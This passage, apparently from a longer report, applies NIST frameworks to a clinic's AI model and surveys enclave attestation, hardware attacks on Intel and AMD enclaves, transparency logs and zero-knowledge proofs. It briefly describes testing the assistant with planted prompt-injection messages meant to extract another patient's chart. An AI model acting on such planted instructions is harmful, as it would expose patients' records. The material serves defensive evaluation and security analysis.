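Colorado's 2024 law dealt with discrimination by AI systems, and the Texas law prohibits certain harmful uses, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves. Neither law was mainly about keeping data confidential, so a clinic that leaked patients' messages could not expect either defence to protect it from a claim under health privacy law. GOVERN 1.1 calls for organisations to understand and manage their legal duties, which include HIPAA for most US clinics.

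Contracts can be more useful to the clinic. If the clinic writes the framework into its agreement with the supplier, the framework becomes binding and the clinic can sue over a breach. But a promise to "follow the NIST AI RMF" gives the clinic little protection when the supplier can choose its own subcategories and accept its own risks. The clinic would do better to specify the outcomes it wants. It could require the supplier to provide its MEASURE 2.10 assessment and its MANAGE 1.4 list of remaining risks, and to state separately who can read messages and for how long.

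Public claims can also create legal duties. If a supplier advertised that it followed the framework but had done none of the work, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. A supplier that had done the work but relied entirely on policy instead of architecture to protect privacy would probably face little legal risk from the claim, because it would be true.

### The revision

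In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* web page, the revision should remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the same topics in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*.

Privacy is not one of the topics the instruction tells NIST to remove. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the main text of version 1.0, so the instruction mostly affects passages on diversity and inclusion. The most obvious is GOVERN 3, a category on workforce diversity. Section 3.6, which covers privacy, could stay unchanged, although the instruction does not prevent NIST from rewriting it as well.

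NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists the framework's revision among the agency's tasks under the Action Plan. In August NIST still described the revision as in progress, and by early December 2026 it had released no new version. Organisations therefore continue to use version 1.0. NIST notes at the top of the Playbook's suggestions that it will update the Playbook only after the framework. The framework has so far kept its name despite the government's change of vocabulary. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency updated the day after the President's order, still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

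The delay creates a small problem for anyone who cites the framework in a contract. If NIST deletes GOVERN 3 and renumbers the rest, the category on third parties could become GOVERN 5. A clinic can avoid a later argument by naming version 1.0 and copying the outcomes it wants into the contract in full. The Texas defence, however, depends on the latest version of the Generative AI Profile. If NIST revises that document too, a company in Texas may have to change what it does to keep the defence, even though the state's law has stayed the same.

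## Applying the NIST framework to one system

Under version 1.0 of the AI RMF, a clinic has to work out what "privacy-enhanced" means for its own assistant. Four other NIST publications add technical detail. Together, they set objectives for engineers, list privacy outcomes, explain how to judge a differential privacy claim, and classify attacks on AI systems.

### Three objectives for engineers

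Brooks, Garcia and colleagues (2017), in *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems*, wrote for US government agencies that had privacy principles but little guidance on building them into computer systems. They proposed three objectives, which Mondaq's *NIST Publishes Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management* quotes in full. In plainer words:

- Predictability means that people and the system's operators can make reliable assumptions about what happens to personal data.
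- Manageability means that someone can change, delete or selectively disclose individual pieces of data.
- Disassociability means that the system connects data to a person or device only as far as its operation requires.

A privacy notice alone doesn't make a system predictable. Brooks and colleagues suggest checking whether users read and understood the notice, not just whether they received it. They also treat technical measures as evidence that a policy is true. If an agency claims that its login service can't see users' personal details, the measures that hide those details from the service support the claim.

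Disassociability comes closest to privacy by architecture. Confidentiality keeps out people without permission, but Brooks and colleagues point out that exposure can harm privacy "even within an authorized perimeter". An engineer with permission to read the operator's logs is inside that perimeter. Brooks and colleagues also reject the common excuse that a system needs to connect data to people because separating the two would be difficult. An agency may decide that separation costs too much, but it should recognise that it is accepting a risk. If an operator tells the clinic that it needs readable logs, the clinic can ask whether the assistant would stop working without them.

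### The Privacy Framework and its unfinished update

NIST's Privacy Framework, first published in 2020, is a voluntary list of outcomes like the AI RMF, but it covers personal data in any technology. NIST (2025) released a draft of version 1.1 that adds a section on AI and suggests using the two frameworks together. One of its categories, Disassociated Processing, contains five outcomes:

| Outcome | What the organisation limits or changes | Example at the clinic |
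|---|---|---|
| CT.DP-P1 | How far anyone can observe people, link their data or single them out | The model runs on the clinic's own computer |
| CT.DP-P2 | How far anyone can identify people | The clinic's software replaces the patient's name with a code |
| CT.DP-P3 | What anyone can infer about people's behaviour or activities | The clinic splits data among systems that can't combine it |
| CT.DP-P4 | Which items a system collects or discloses | The request includes the medication list but not the address |
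| CT.DP-P5 | The exact values, by substituting derived ones | The request gives "over 18" instead of a date of birth |

The NIST Privacy Framework is more specific than the AI RMF's section on privacy. For outcome CT.DP-P1, NIST gives the examples of processing on local devices and privacy-preserving cryptography. But as with the AI RMF, an organisation can choose among the outcomes, so an operator could follow the Privacy Framework and leave this one out.

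NIST also acknowledges that hiding data from an organisation can conflict with letting people see their own data. The draft leaves each organisation to balance the two through a privacy risk assessment.

In April 2025 NIST promised a final version of Privacy Framework 1.1 by the end of that year. In January 2026 NIST said it was coming soon, but on 5 November the framework was still a draft, according to Centraleyes' *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* (2026). As with the AI RMF, a contract that cites the framework should therefore name the version.

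### Checking a differential privacy claim

If the clinic's supplier fine-tunes a model on patients' messages, the supplier may advertise differential privacy. NIST gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody can re-identify a person in the data. Near and colleagues wrote their guidelines to help buyers judge such claims, and arranged the relevant conditions in a pyramid. NIST explains that each part of the pyramid protects privacy only as well as the parts below it allow.

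Suppose the supplier advertises ε = 2. The clinic could work down the pyramid like this:

1. The top contains the most direct measures of the guarantee, such as ε. The clinic asks for δ and the unit of privacy too, because two guarantees with the same ε may not be comparable if either of these differs.
2. The middle contains conditions that can undermine the guarantee, such as poor security. The clinic asks who can read the original messages during training and who checked the software.
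3. The bottom contains underlying conditions, including how the supplier collects the data. The clinic asks whether the supplier needs a copy of the messages at all.

In their 2023 draft, Near and colleagues warned that a leak of the raw data would "completely nullify" the guarantee. A supplier could therefore train a model correctly at ε = 2 and still expose every patient by leaving the training messages on a badly protected server. They also warned that the software, like cryptography, is easy to get wrong, and recommended using existing libraries. They meant the guidelines as a first step towards standards for certifying systems. Without a certificate to rely on, the clinic has to ask the supplier about its data security and software itself.

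### A common vocabulary for attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft NIST report (SP 2400-102) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, classifies attacks on AI systems by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST is taking comments until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), this edition focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index for them.

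The classification can help a clinic turn a vague worry, such as "someone might hack the assistant", into a test. The clinic could describe an attacker who wants another patient's chart (the goal), can send messages through the portal (the capability), has never seen the assistant's instructions (the knowledge) and acts after the clinic has started using the assistant (the stage). A tester can then write messages that this attacker might send and count how many succeed.

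However, a list of attacks doesn't cover everything that can harm privacy. Brooks and colleagues give the example of smart electricity meters, which can reveal when people are at home while working as intended. They prefer to look for a "problematic data action", meaning anything a system does with personal data that causes problems for people. An operator that keeps patients' messages for 30 days under its own rules is not attacking anyone, so the clinic has to record that risk separately from the attacks.

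### Two designs for the clinic's assistant

Suppose two suppliers offer the clinic the same model. The first sells an ordinary cloud service. Its operator processes messages in readable form, logs them and deletes them after 30 days. The contract forbids any other use. The second supplier's operator runs the model in a secure enclave and keeps no message logs. The clinic's software checks the enclave before sending anything.

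The clinic prepares a file on each design, with an entry for the requirement, the evidence, the remaining risk and the person who signs under each of the AI RMF's four functions. NIST prescribes no such form and leaves job titles to the organisation, so the signatures are one sensible arrangement for a small clinic. The first function is MAP:

| MAP | Ordinary service | Enclave service |
|---|---|---|
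| Requirement | Only authorised staff may read a patient's message, and the operator deletes it after 30 days | Nobody at the operator can read a patient's message, and the operator keeps no copy |
| Evidence | A data map that shows the message on the server, in the log and, if a filter flags it, with a reviewer | A data map that shows readable text only inside the enclave, with billing records outside it |
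| Remaining risk | The map may omit a company that also receives data | The same |
| Who signs | The clinic's privacy officer | The same |

The data map corresponds to outcome ID.IM-P8 in the Privacy Framework, which covers each thing a system does with data and the role of every company involved. Both maps can be accurate and complete, but one design's requirement limits who has permission to read a message, while the other's limits who is technically able to read it. The AI RMF allows either requirement, so the clinic in effect chooses its level of protection when it sets the requirement, before it tests anything.

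| MEASURE | Ordinary service | Enclave service |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Check that the operator restricts access and deletes messages on time | Check that the enclave runs the approved software and that this software logs no messages |
| Evidence | The contract, the deletion setting and an auditor's report | A signed statement from the chip and an independent review of the software |
| Remaining risk | Staff may misuse their access, or a copy may survive in a backup | A flaw in the chip or the software may expose messages |
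| Who signs | A reviewer who did not build the assistant | The same |

The clinic can also estimate how many messages a thief could take. If 200 patients write each day, the ordinary service holds about 6,000 readable messages at any time. If the enclave needs five seconds for each message, it holds readable text for about 17 minutes a day in total, usually one message at a time. A thief who broke in briefly would get thousands of messages from the ordinary service and perhaps one from the enclave. A thief who stayed for 30 days would get about 12,000 from the ordinary service, only twice the 6,000 from the enclave.

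A count of messages is a poor measure of the harm to a patient. Brooks and colleagues admit that this harm is hard to measure and suggest stand-ins such as legal costs and loss of trust. These could mislead the clinic, because if a leak revealed a patient's pregnancy to her employer, she might lose her job while the clinic lost almost nothing.

The tests for prompt injection would be much the same for both designs, since an enclave does not make the model better at ignoring planted instructions. Suppose the clinic tries 300 messages containing planted instructions and none succeeds. It can then be about 95% confident that this kind of attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a 1% success rate would give only a 5% chance of 300 failures in a row. A real attacker may think of something the clinic did not try.

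| MANAGE | Ordinary service | Enclave service |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Limit the operator's access and make it pay for leaks | Send nothing if the enclave fails its check |
| Evidence | The access rules and the contract's compensation terms | A test in which the clinic's software refused to use a server with unapproved software |
| Remaining risk | Staff, a court or a new owner could read up to 30 days of messages | Hardware flaws, information that leaks through the size and timing of traffic, and no operator log to help investigate a complaint |
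| Who signs | The clinic's director | The same |

In the Privacy Framework draft, NIST describes contracts as a way to share or transfer risk with other organisations, and privacy notices and consent as ways to share it with individuals. The operator of the ordinary service could therefore tell the patient about the risk of staff misuse and record that risk as "shared" with her. This is an odd use of the word, since she gains no power to reduce the risk. The clinic's file should state that she still bears it.

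The director signs because accepting a risk to patients is not a technical decision. The Privacy Framework draft makes an organisation's leaders accountable for privacy risk. The draft NIST guide *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) recommends using registers of technology risks to build a profile of risks across the enterprise, with oversight from senior leaders. The clinic's profile would then list "the operator's staff can read messages for 30 days" alongside risks such as fire and staff shortages.

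| GOVERN | Ordinary service | Enclave service |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Review the operator's conduct and terms every year | Have an expert review each new version of the enclave's software before the clinic accepts it |
| Evidence | Audit reports and notices of changed terms | A list of accepted versions and the reviews behind them |
| Remaining risk | The operator may change a setting between audits | The reviewer may miss a harmful change |
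| Who signs | The clinic's director | The same |

The contracts and audits also correspond to outcomes in the Privacy Framework draft. GV.DE-P2 covers contracts with other companies that handle the data, and GV.DE-P4 covers regular checks that those companies meet their obligations. NIST lists audits and test results as possible checks, so the annual report and the review of each software version both qualify.

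All 16 entries in each file are now filled in. The four signatures and the remaining risk under MAP are the same in both. The other 11 entries differ, but NIST provides no score for ranking the two files. Someone who only counted risks might prefer the ordinary service, because its main weakness fits on one line, while the enclave's supplier has to list several obscure ones.

A better comparison excludes all evidence that depends on the operator's word. The ordinary service would lose the deletion setting and the access rules. The auditor's report would remain, though it covers only what the auditor saw at the time. The contract would not show whether anyone had read a message. The enclave service would keep the chip's statement and the independent review. Both are evidence about the system that handles the message, although the clinic still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the reviewer.

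### Personal facts that the controls miss

With either design, the assistant can still infer from a patient's nausea and folic acid that she is pregnant. Landis and Kroll (2024), in *Mitigating Inference Risks with the NIST Privacy Framework*, tested how well that framework handles such inferences. They found that only one outcome in version 1.0, CT.DP-P3, mentions inferences. NIST maps it to nine of the security and privacy controls in its SP 800-53 catalogue.

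Landis and Kroll chose four incidents from before the framework existed. For each, they asked which of the nine controls could have helped, whether the organisations involved had already applied them and, if so, why the controls failed.

| Incident | What outsiders could work out | Relevant controls, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT published course records from edX | Which student a record belonged to | 8 |
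| New York City published taxi trips | Who some of the drivers and passengers were | 8 |
| The fitness app Strava published a map of its users' exercise | Where military bases and a secret CIA site were | 4 |
| A Domino's franchise owner tracked pizza orders in Washington | When the Pentagon was unusually busy | 4 |

The controls were much more relevant to connecting an anonymous record to a person (re-identification) than to deducing sensitive facts from data that names nobody. Strava had combined its users' routes so thoroughly that an analyst would struggle to pick out any one person. But bright exercise tracks in an empty part of Afghanistan revealed where soldiers were living. In three cases across the Strava and Domino's incidents, an organisation had fully applied a relevant control, but the deduction still succeeded.

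Landis and Kroll also examined the 83 controls in SP 800-53 that mention personally identifiable information. They concluded that 40 needed rewording because those controls protected listed types of data, such as names, but overlooked other details that could reveal someone's identity. They recommended linking more existing controls to CT.DP-P3 and training staff to recognise how outsiders make deductions.

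The study is good evidence that an organisation could apply these controls and miss an important kind of risk. It can't show how often this happens, because Landis and Kroll selected only four incidents and had to judge much of what the organisations had done from public documents. None of the four involved a language model, and in the Strava and Domino's cases the main victims were military and intelligence organisations. The clinic's problem is closer to one Landis and Kroll mention in passing, where the retailer Target inferred a customer's pregnancy from her shopping.

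NIST kept the wording of CT.DP-P3 in its 2025 draft, with decentralised processing and distributed architectures as the examples. These would not help the clinic much, because its software sends the model the patient's symptoms and medication list in the same request. The clinic could leave folic acid off the list when it isn't relevant, or test whether drafts mention conditions that the patient did not raise. Either way, it should add "the assistant may infer a pregnancy" to the remaining risks in both files.

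### What a health profile could require

A profile for health care could set minimum requirements that the AI RMF leaves open. NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure is a possible model. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) explain that the profile will help operators of essential services communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers. They want it to contain "practical, actionable, and measurable steps". Their examples of trustworthy features include verifiable performance guarantees and diagnostic assistants with an AI bill of materials (essentially a list of a system's components).

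The note is mainly about reliability and safety in places such as industrial plants. It never mentions privacy, although the profile will cover the AI RMF's characteristics of trustworthy AI, and privacy is one of them. Hospitals could ask NIST to adapt the same ideas to patients' data, since NIST's *Concept Note* page invites every critical-infrastructure sector to take part. A health profile might include these four requirements:

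1. The supplier states who can read a patient's message, as well as who may.
2. A bill of materials lists every model, tool and company that receives any of the message.
3. The customer can check the main privacy claims without relying on the operator's word.
4. The clinic gives patients a short account of the risks that remain.

The ordinary service could meet the first, second and fourth requirements by disclosing its staff's access honestly. It would fail the third, so the clinic's file would have a gap where it now has an acceptable entry. Following the profile would still be voluntary, but a hospital could make the third requirement a condition of purchase.

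A health profile would also have to specify who keeps records of what the assistant did. Sheh and Stanley want diagnostic assistants to give "traceable, auditable rationales", and an auditor may need the original messages to trace a bad recommendation. Requiring the operator to keep those messages would rule out the enclave service's best feature. The clinic already stores the patient's message in her medical record, so it could keep the assistant's draft and the software version there too. An investigator could then examine a mistake even if the operator had kept nothing.

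## Proving which software a server runs

The enclave supplier in the clinic's comparison promises that nobody at the operator can read a patient's message and that the server keeps no copy. This promise combines the claims that the server ran a particular program, that the program protects privacy, and that no other path carried the data. The clinic can't inspect the server itself, but its software can request a signed statement from the server's chip identifying the program the server started. Producing and checking this statement is called remote attestation. The statement is direct evidence only for the first claim.

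### How remote attestation works

Attestation relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns any file into 64 characters. Changing a single letter gives a completely different result. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second program with the same hash as the first. If the operator added one line of code to save patients' messages, the program's hash would change.

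A signature shows who vouches for a hash. The toy version of RSA used earlier to encrypt numbers can also sign them. Suppose the hash is 2. The chip raises it to the power of 7, its secret number, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29. Anyone can then raise 29 to the power of 3, the public number, and divide by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the hash, so whoever made the signature must have known the secret number. Real chips use much larger numbers and other signature schemes.

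Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that Meta updated in October 2026, describes the process on an AMD server. When a user asks for a summary of her messages, it works roughly like this:

1. As the server starts the enclave, a security processor inside the AMD chip hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up settings. Each layer of software then checks the hash of the next layer before loading it, up to the AI application.
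2. The user's phone asks for a connection and includes a random number.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys for the connection and keeps the private one to itself.
4. The chip signs a report that covers the hashes, the version of its own firmware, the enclave's new public key and the phone's random number. Each chip has its own signing key.
5. The phone checks the signature. It also checks that AMD certified the chip's key, using a copy of AMD's root key stored in the WhatsApp app.
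6. The phone checks that the random number is the one it sent, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the software appears in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare.
7. If every check succeeds, the phone sends the request over the encrypted connection. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an early version of Meta's system left out the number. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have copied its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere and received users' messages indefinitely. Meta fixed this before launch.

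Another weakness is that the chip's report may not come from the machine that receives the data. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, whose team tested seven ways of tying a chip's report to an encrypted connection. None of them prevented an attack in which the user's device verifies a genuine server but encrypts the data for a malicious one. Meta's system was among those affected. A draft submitted to the IETF, which sets internet standards, lists the phone's random number as Meta's way of tying the report to the connection, and the October version of Meta's white paper still describes this method.

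Even when all the checks work, they mainly show how the server started. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a valid report as evidence that a genuine enclave launched with approved software. If that software can load new code after launch, its behavior might change, so it has to block unapproved code.

### From a hash to a program people can read

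The chip would also sign the hash of a program that copies every message to an advertising database. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that running software in an enclave doesn't by itself restrict its use of the network or the disk, so someone has to check what the software does as well as which software it is.

To do that, outsiders need more than the hash. The table lists what an operator can publish, and the problem that remains each time.

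| What the operator publishes | What an outsider can do with it | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A hash | Notice when the program changes | The hash gives no clue to what the program does |
| The compiled program | Confirm that it has the right hash, run it and take it apart | Compiled code is slow and difficult to read |
| The source code | Read the instructions as programmers wrote them | The server may run a program built from different source code |
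| A reproducible build | Compile the source code and get a program with the same hash | The tools that compile it could add something harmful |
| A transparency log | See every version that users' devices will accept | Perhaps nobody examines the entries |

Reproducible builds take effort because compiling the same source code twice often produces slightly different files. The tools may insert the date or a folder name, and a single different character gives a completely different hash. Engineers have to remove every such difference before an outsider can get a matching hash. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress on this but full reproducibility remained difficult.

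Without a public transparency log, an operator could publish a harmless program for researchers and run an altered version for one journalist. If users' devices accept only programs in the log, the operator has to list the altered version where researchers could find it.

Most such logs use a Merkle tree to make tampering visible. Suppose a log contains four releases. The log's operator hashes each release, then hashes the results in pairs, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Hashing those two results together gives a "root" hash for the whole log. Changing or deleting a release changes the root. To prove that release 3 is in the log, the operator sends the hash of release 4 and the combined hash of releases 1 and 2. The user's device can then calculate the root and compare it with the log's root. A log with a million releases would need only about 20 hashes for the same proof.

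The log's operator could still keep two logs that each look consistent, and show one to the journalist and the other to everybody else. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* explains that catching this takes someone besides the operator, such as readers who compare what they see or independent witnesses. Some newer designs instead run the log itself in another enclave, though that means relying on that enclave too.

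### What Apple, Google and Meta publish

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the most open of the three large systems. Apple publishes the software image of every version it puts into use and records each one in an "append-only and cryptographically tamper-proof transparency log" (Apple, quoted in Willison, 2024). Users' devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running a listed version. To run a version that saved requests, Apple would have to list it publicly or first change the software on users' devices.

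Researchers can download the images and start them in a simulated server on a Mac with 16 gigabytes of memory. Apple says the simulation changes the start-up process and the operating system's kernel, but runs the rest of the software exactly as a real server does. Researchers can send requests to a demonstration model, test changes to the software, and check that the log is consistent. Apple also offers up to $100,000 to anyone who can make a server run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

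Apple has published source code for only some components, including those that produce and check attestations, so outsiders can't rebuild a whole image from source. They can use the hash in the log to confirm that they have the right compiled program, but they have to reverse-engineer much of it to understand it.

For the version in Google's data centres, Apple promised in June 2026 to publish all compiled programs and to give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode. InfoQ reported in July that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. Google Cloud says the software that manages the enclaves on those servers is open source.

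Google was much less open about its own system, Private AI Compute, when the system launched in November 2025. Google published hashes of the server programs before using them, but not the programs themselves, so an outsider could see that Google had listed a new version but not whether that version saved messages. Google planned to let experts inspect both the attestations and the programs in later releases.

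Apple's and Meta's apps check a server's attestation themselves, whereas a phone using Google's system relies on Google to do it. According to NCC Group's review for Google, the phone encrypts its data with a public key, and Google's internal systems check the server's attestation before letting the server use the matching private key.

Meta gives "eligible researchers" compiled programs and its lists of withdrawn software and authorised servers. It keeps the AI models and the system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) private, and publishes only their hashes. A system prompt can't open a network connection by itself, but if the assistant can search the web, the prompt may affect how much of a private message the assistant includes in a search.

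| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute, November 2025 | Meta's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server programs | Anyone can download them | Hashes only | Available to eligible researchers |
| Public record | Log that researchers can test for consistency | Ledger of hashes | Log kept by Cloudflare, without a Merkle tree |
| Who checks the attestation | User's device | Google's internal systems | User's device |

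Meta releases a new base image for its servers every week, and each image expires within weeks. When an image contains a security fix that another company has disclosed in confidence, Meta may withhold the image from researchers for around 90 days. By then, the servers could have stopped using it two months earlier. Researchers might still discover past misuse, but too late to protect the messages.

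### What the user still has to trust

After a successful check, the user still depends on five things:

- The chip maker has to build a chip that keeps memory private and measures software correctly. CENSUS, a security firm, tested Intel and Nvidia attestation together and found firmware that outsiders could not verify.
- The signing keys have to stay secret. Anyone who obtains one can sign a false report.
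- The software on the user's own device has to carry out the checks. Meta writes the WhatsApp app that checks Meta's servers, and Apple writes the software that checks Apple's.
- Competent researchers have to read the published programs, and tell people what they find.
- The programs and the attestation system have to be free of serious bugs.

The user's own device is the easiest of these to forget. If an update to the app removed the check in step 6, the phone would accept an unlisted server, and the log would not show it. A researcher could discover this by examining the app, but not from the server's attestation. In the clinic, a programmer at the records supplier might cause the same problem by switching off a failing check to get the service working again.

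Attestation can miss some bugs. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system before launch, eight of them severe. In one, the server loaded a settings file after the chip had measured the software. A malicious employee could have used that file to load code that recorded every message, and the attestation would have remained valid. In another, the system accepted the version number that the firmware reported instead of checking AMD's certificate, so an attacker with old, vulnerable firmware could have reported a false version. Meta fixed both problems, but Trail of Bits expects other enclave systems to repeat such mistakes.

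### Attacks on enclave hardware

In 2025 two groups of researchers published three attacks showing that someone with physical access to a server could cheaply defeat an enclave's protection by attaching a device to the server's memory. A fourth attack followed in September 2026. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's enclave technologies, and SEV-SNP is AMD's. DDR5 is the current generation of server memory, and DDR4 is the previous one.

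| Attack | Hardware | What researchers obtained | Equipment | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Readable data from SGX, and a way to defeat AMD's attestation | $50 | Brief physical access |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | A server's attestation key | Under $1,000 | Physical access |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD enclave | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the server's software |
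| DDRop, 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Readable data and forged attestations on TDX, and interference with protected machines on AMD | $159 | One brief visit and control of the server's software |

SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that the attack worked on fully patched systems and that no software update can fix the flaw. WireTap extracted a key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

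A stolen attestation key can affect far more than one server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, took a key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign false reports for software running with no protection. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from one computer as if it belonged to another. The signatures would be valid in both cases, so a user's device might send a patient's message to a machine where anyone could read it.

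In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues made a genuine Intel chip sign a report that described an altered virtual machine as the approved one, without needing to steal a key. This also worked in TDX's stronger optional mode, although that mode did prevent them from reading other customers' data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack of this kind to work on DDR5 memory.

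Intel and AMD replied to the 2025 attacks that they do not design these products to withstand physical access. Intel kept that position in its response titled *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. After the Battering RAM attack, Intel also recommended physically guarding servers and said that a feature in some of its processors offers additional protection. Intel is replacing SGX with TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but this will not solve the problem because the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks both defeated TDX.

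The makers' position is reasonable if the operator is honest and guards its buildings well, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to protect users from the operator. Chuang and colleagues make the same criticism of services that use enclaves to remove the need to trust the operator, because the chips still rely on the operator for physical security. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data centre staff, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways an attacker might get access. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. DDRop's parts cost roughly a thousandth of the $170,000 or so that Chuang and colleagues cite as an earlier estimate for this kind of equipment.

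Two other attacks in 2026 needed no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how malicious software that manages a server's virtual machines could read and change the memory of AMD enclaves, or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* lets privileged software on a server extract data from AMD enclaves, and AMD has assigned the flaw a vulnerability number. Such attacks are more convenient for a dishonest operator than physical ones because the operator already controls that software. But chip makers can sometimes fix these flaws with new firmware. Meta's app rejects servers with firmware below a minimum version, which Meta could raise once a fix exists.

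Operators can limit the damage from stolen keys by accepting only particular chips in known locations. Meta keeps a list of authorised servers in its public log, and Apple keeps a record of all the Google hardware it uses. A key stolen from an unlisted server should then fail the check. A key from a listed server would still pass, so the user also relies on the operator's promise to guard its own data centre.

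An enclave is still a large improvement on an ordinary server, but someone at the operator could read a patient's message by breaking the chip's protection or exploiting a serious bug. The equipment to break the protection now costs less than a phone. The clinic therefore shouldn't take the claim that "nobody at the operator can read a patient's message" literally.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. An AI operator could publish a hash of its model, run the model on a request, and return the answer with a proof that the model matching the hash produced it. The customer could check the proof without seeing the model's parameters or trusting a chip maker. This would help a clinic that suspects its supplier of charging for a large model but using a cheaper one.

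Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose an operator multiplies a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and reports the answer as (19, 22) and (43, 50). A customer can check it like this:

1. Add up each row of the second table to get 11 and 15.
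2. Combine these with the first table: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
3. Add up each row of the operator's answer. The totals are also 41 and 93, so the answer passes.

If the operator had reported 51 instead of 50, the last total would have been 94. A real checker multiplies the columns by random numbers before adding, so the operator can't arrange for two errors to cancel. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications, while one check takes about 50 million. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) uses this method, known as Freivalds' algorithm, to let an enclave check the work of an untrusted GPU.

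The customer has to see the tables to make this check, so it is not a zero-knowledge proof on its own. To hide the model's parameters, the operator has to translate the whole calculation into a special mathematical form and build a proof from it. This takes far longer than running the model. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, proofs for the clinic's 200 messages a day would take about 50 hours of computing. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* still describes the computing these proofs need as prohibitive for large models and long texts.

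Random checks take less computation. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the operator publishes a hash of its model and records some of the model's internal scores as it answers each request. An auditor later picks a few requests and tests whether the stated model could have produced those scores. If the operator used a cheaper model for one request in ten, and the auditor could always detect the substitution in a request it checked, checking 50 random requests would catch the operator about 99.5% of the time. The records take up about one kilobyte per token. Keeping them is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep nothing, but an auditor can test a request only if someone has saved the necessary data.

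Neither a zero-knowledge proof nor attestation can show that the operator kept no copy of the patient's message. A zero-knowledge proof shows that an answer came from running a particular model on a request, so an operator that saved the message beforehand could still produce a valid proof. In this arrangement the proof hides the model from the customer, but the operator still needs the message in readable form. Attestation is more useful for privacy because it covers the whole program, including any instruction to save the message.

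### Other paths for the data

The three claims in the supplier's promise need different evidence, and each can be false while the others are true.

| Claim | Main evidence | How it could be false at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| This program ran | A valid attestation | Someone has forged the report with a stolen key |
| This program protects privacy | Researchers' examination of the published program | The approved program has a bug that writes messages to a log |
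| No other path carried the data | A map of every system that handles the message, and checks on each | The records software also sends a copy to an ordinary server |

The claim about other paths is the hardest to establish, because the attestation covers only the server that produced it. Suppose the records supplier adds an error-reporting tool that sends the patient's message to an outside company in each report. Both supporting claims would still be true, because the enclave would still run the approved program and the program would still delete her message after replying.

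Pixel phones log their requests to Private AI Compute, and users can open the log in the settings. Google presents this as a way to see when the phone uses the system. Users can find requests they didn't expect, but the log isn't designed to show whether another app sent the same text elsewhere.

The clinic is in a better position, because the message starts on its side. Its network staff can list every outside address that the records software contacts, block all but the necessary ones, and investigate if the software sends more data than the requests should need. They could also put an invented patient with an unusual name into a test system and search the outgoing data for that name before the software encrypts it. This test would probably catch the error-reporting tool. If the records software runs on the supplier's servers, the test wouldn't catch a copy made there after the message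 arrived, and the clinic would need the supplier's cooperation to look further.

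## Testing and auditing a service from outside

Outsiders need other methods when an operator offers no attestation, or when they want to check anything outside the attested server. They can examine the client software, query the model, rely on an auditor the company lets in, or ask an authority to investigate.

### Reading the software on the user's side

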